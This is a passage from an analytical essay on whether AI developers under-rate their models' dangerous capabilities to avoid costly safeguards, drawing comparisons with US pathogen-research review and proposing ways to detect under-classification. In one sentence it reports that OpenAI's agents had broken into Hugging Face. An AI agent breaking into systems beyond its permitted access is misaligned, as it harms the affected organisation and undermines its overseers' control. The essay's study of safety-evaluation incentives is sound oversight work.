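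These ratings count against the idea that costly safeguards always push classifications down, but other explanations fit too. OpenAI had spent months preparing for models that would be High in biology before it rated ChatGPT agent, so much of the work was already done. It accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex but disputed that the rating required safeguards against misalignment, so it avoided part of the burden. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the Astra rating, and few people would have believed a low cyber rating.

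A high rating can also work as advertising. Altman's remark that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" sounds more like a boast than a warning. If the label in the invented example brought in $20 million of new business instead of losing the same amount, the developer's cutoff would fall from 50 to 30 percent. For products that compete on ability, the advertising effect could be larger than the stigma.

Developers announce their cautious ratings, while a model wrongly rated low looks like any other low-rated model. These announcements can show that developers sometimes resist the incentive to under-classify, but not how often they give in to it.

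### What pathogen research shows

Biology has a longer history than AI of organisations deciding whether their own work needs extra scrutiny. In December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services set up a special review for research that might make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. The agency that wanted to fund a project screened it first and referred it for review only if it seemed to qualify. By early 2023, the department had reviewed three projects.

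The number is small for several reasons. The rules covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and they excluded work for vaccines and disease surveillance. They also applied only if researchers could be "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen. In January 2023, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not set a standard for that phrase. Later that year, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended a broader definition.

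In one disputed case, NIH decided that a grant for work on bat coronaviruses fell outside the definition of research that needed review, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected humans. The decision was consistent with the rules, and it also let the grant go ahead without further delay. The total of three reviewed projects is therefore not enough to tell whether funders were avoiding the review, the definition was too narrow, or few scientists proposed such experiments. The comparison is still useful for AI, because the body that did the first screening had an interest in the result and outsiders had no list of the projects it had decided not to refer.

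Little direct research seems to exist on whether laboratories choose lower biosafety levels to save money. They have a reason to, since a Level 3 laboratory needs controlled airflow, special equipment and more training. NIH had scientific grounds for moving SARS-CoV-2 to a lower risk group, but laboratories that wanted less expensive safeguards would also have welcomed the decision.

### How to tell honest revisions from convenient ones

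An honest revision and a cost-driven one look the same from outside. In both cases the company raises a threshold or reports a low finding, and gives a reasonable explanation. Even its staff may not know which kind of revision it was, because people find an argument more convincing when it also saves them work. Some evidence would still favour one motive over the other.

The simplest step would be for a company to score its models under both the old and new thresholds whenever it changes one. Anthropic did this for the virology test, so readers could see that the new threshold made no difference to Opus 4.6. If it had done the same for version 3.3, readers would know whether the rewrite had moved any model across a threshold. It would also help if companies published the test results they had seen when they decided on a change, because raising a threshold before anyone has tested the next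 model is much less suspicious than raising it a week after.

Researchers could also compare thresholds that trigger expensive safeguards with those that trigger almost none. If cost drives the revisions, the first group should rise more often. Anthropic kept revising its thresholds after version 3 had made crossing them less expensive, which is weak evidence that something other than cost drove the revisions. However, the automated-research threshold still carries some duties, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports.

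Outsiders with no stake in the result could repeat the assessment. If they regularly got better performance from the models than the developer had, especially from models just below a threshold that triggers costly safeguards, that would suggest the developer wasn't trying hard enough. METR's reviews come closest to this so far, though METR mainly judged Anthropic's evidence.

Another way to look for under-classification is the method economists use to detect tax avoidance, which is to check whether unusually many people report incomes just below a tax bracket's limit. Under-classification should likewise produce unusually many models with scores just below a threshold. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored slightly below the threshold on the 45 software problems, but two related models are too few to show a pattern. That would take results from dozens of models and several developers.
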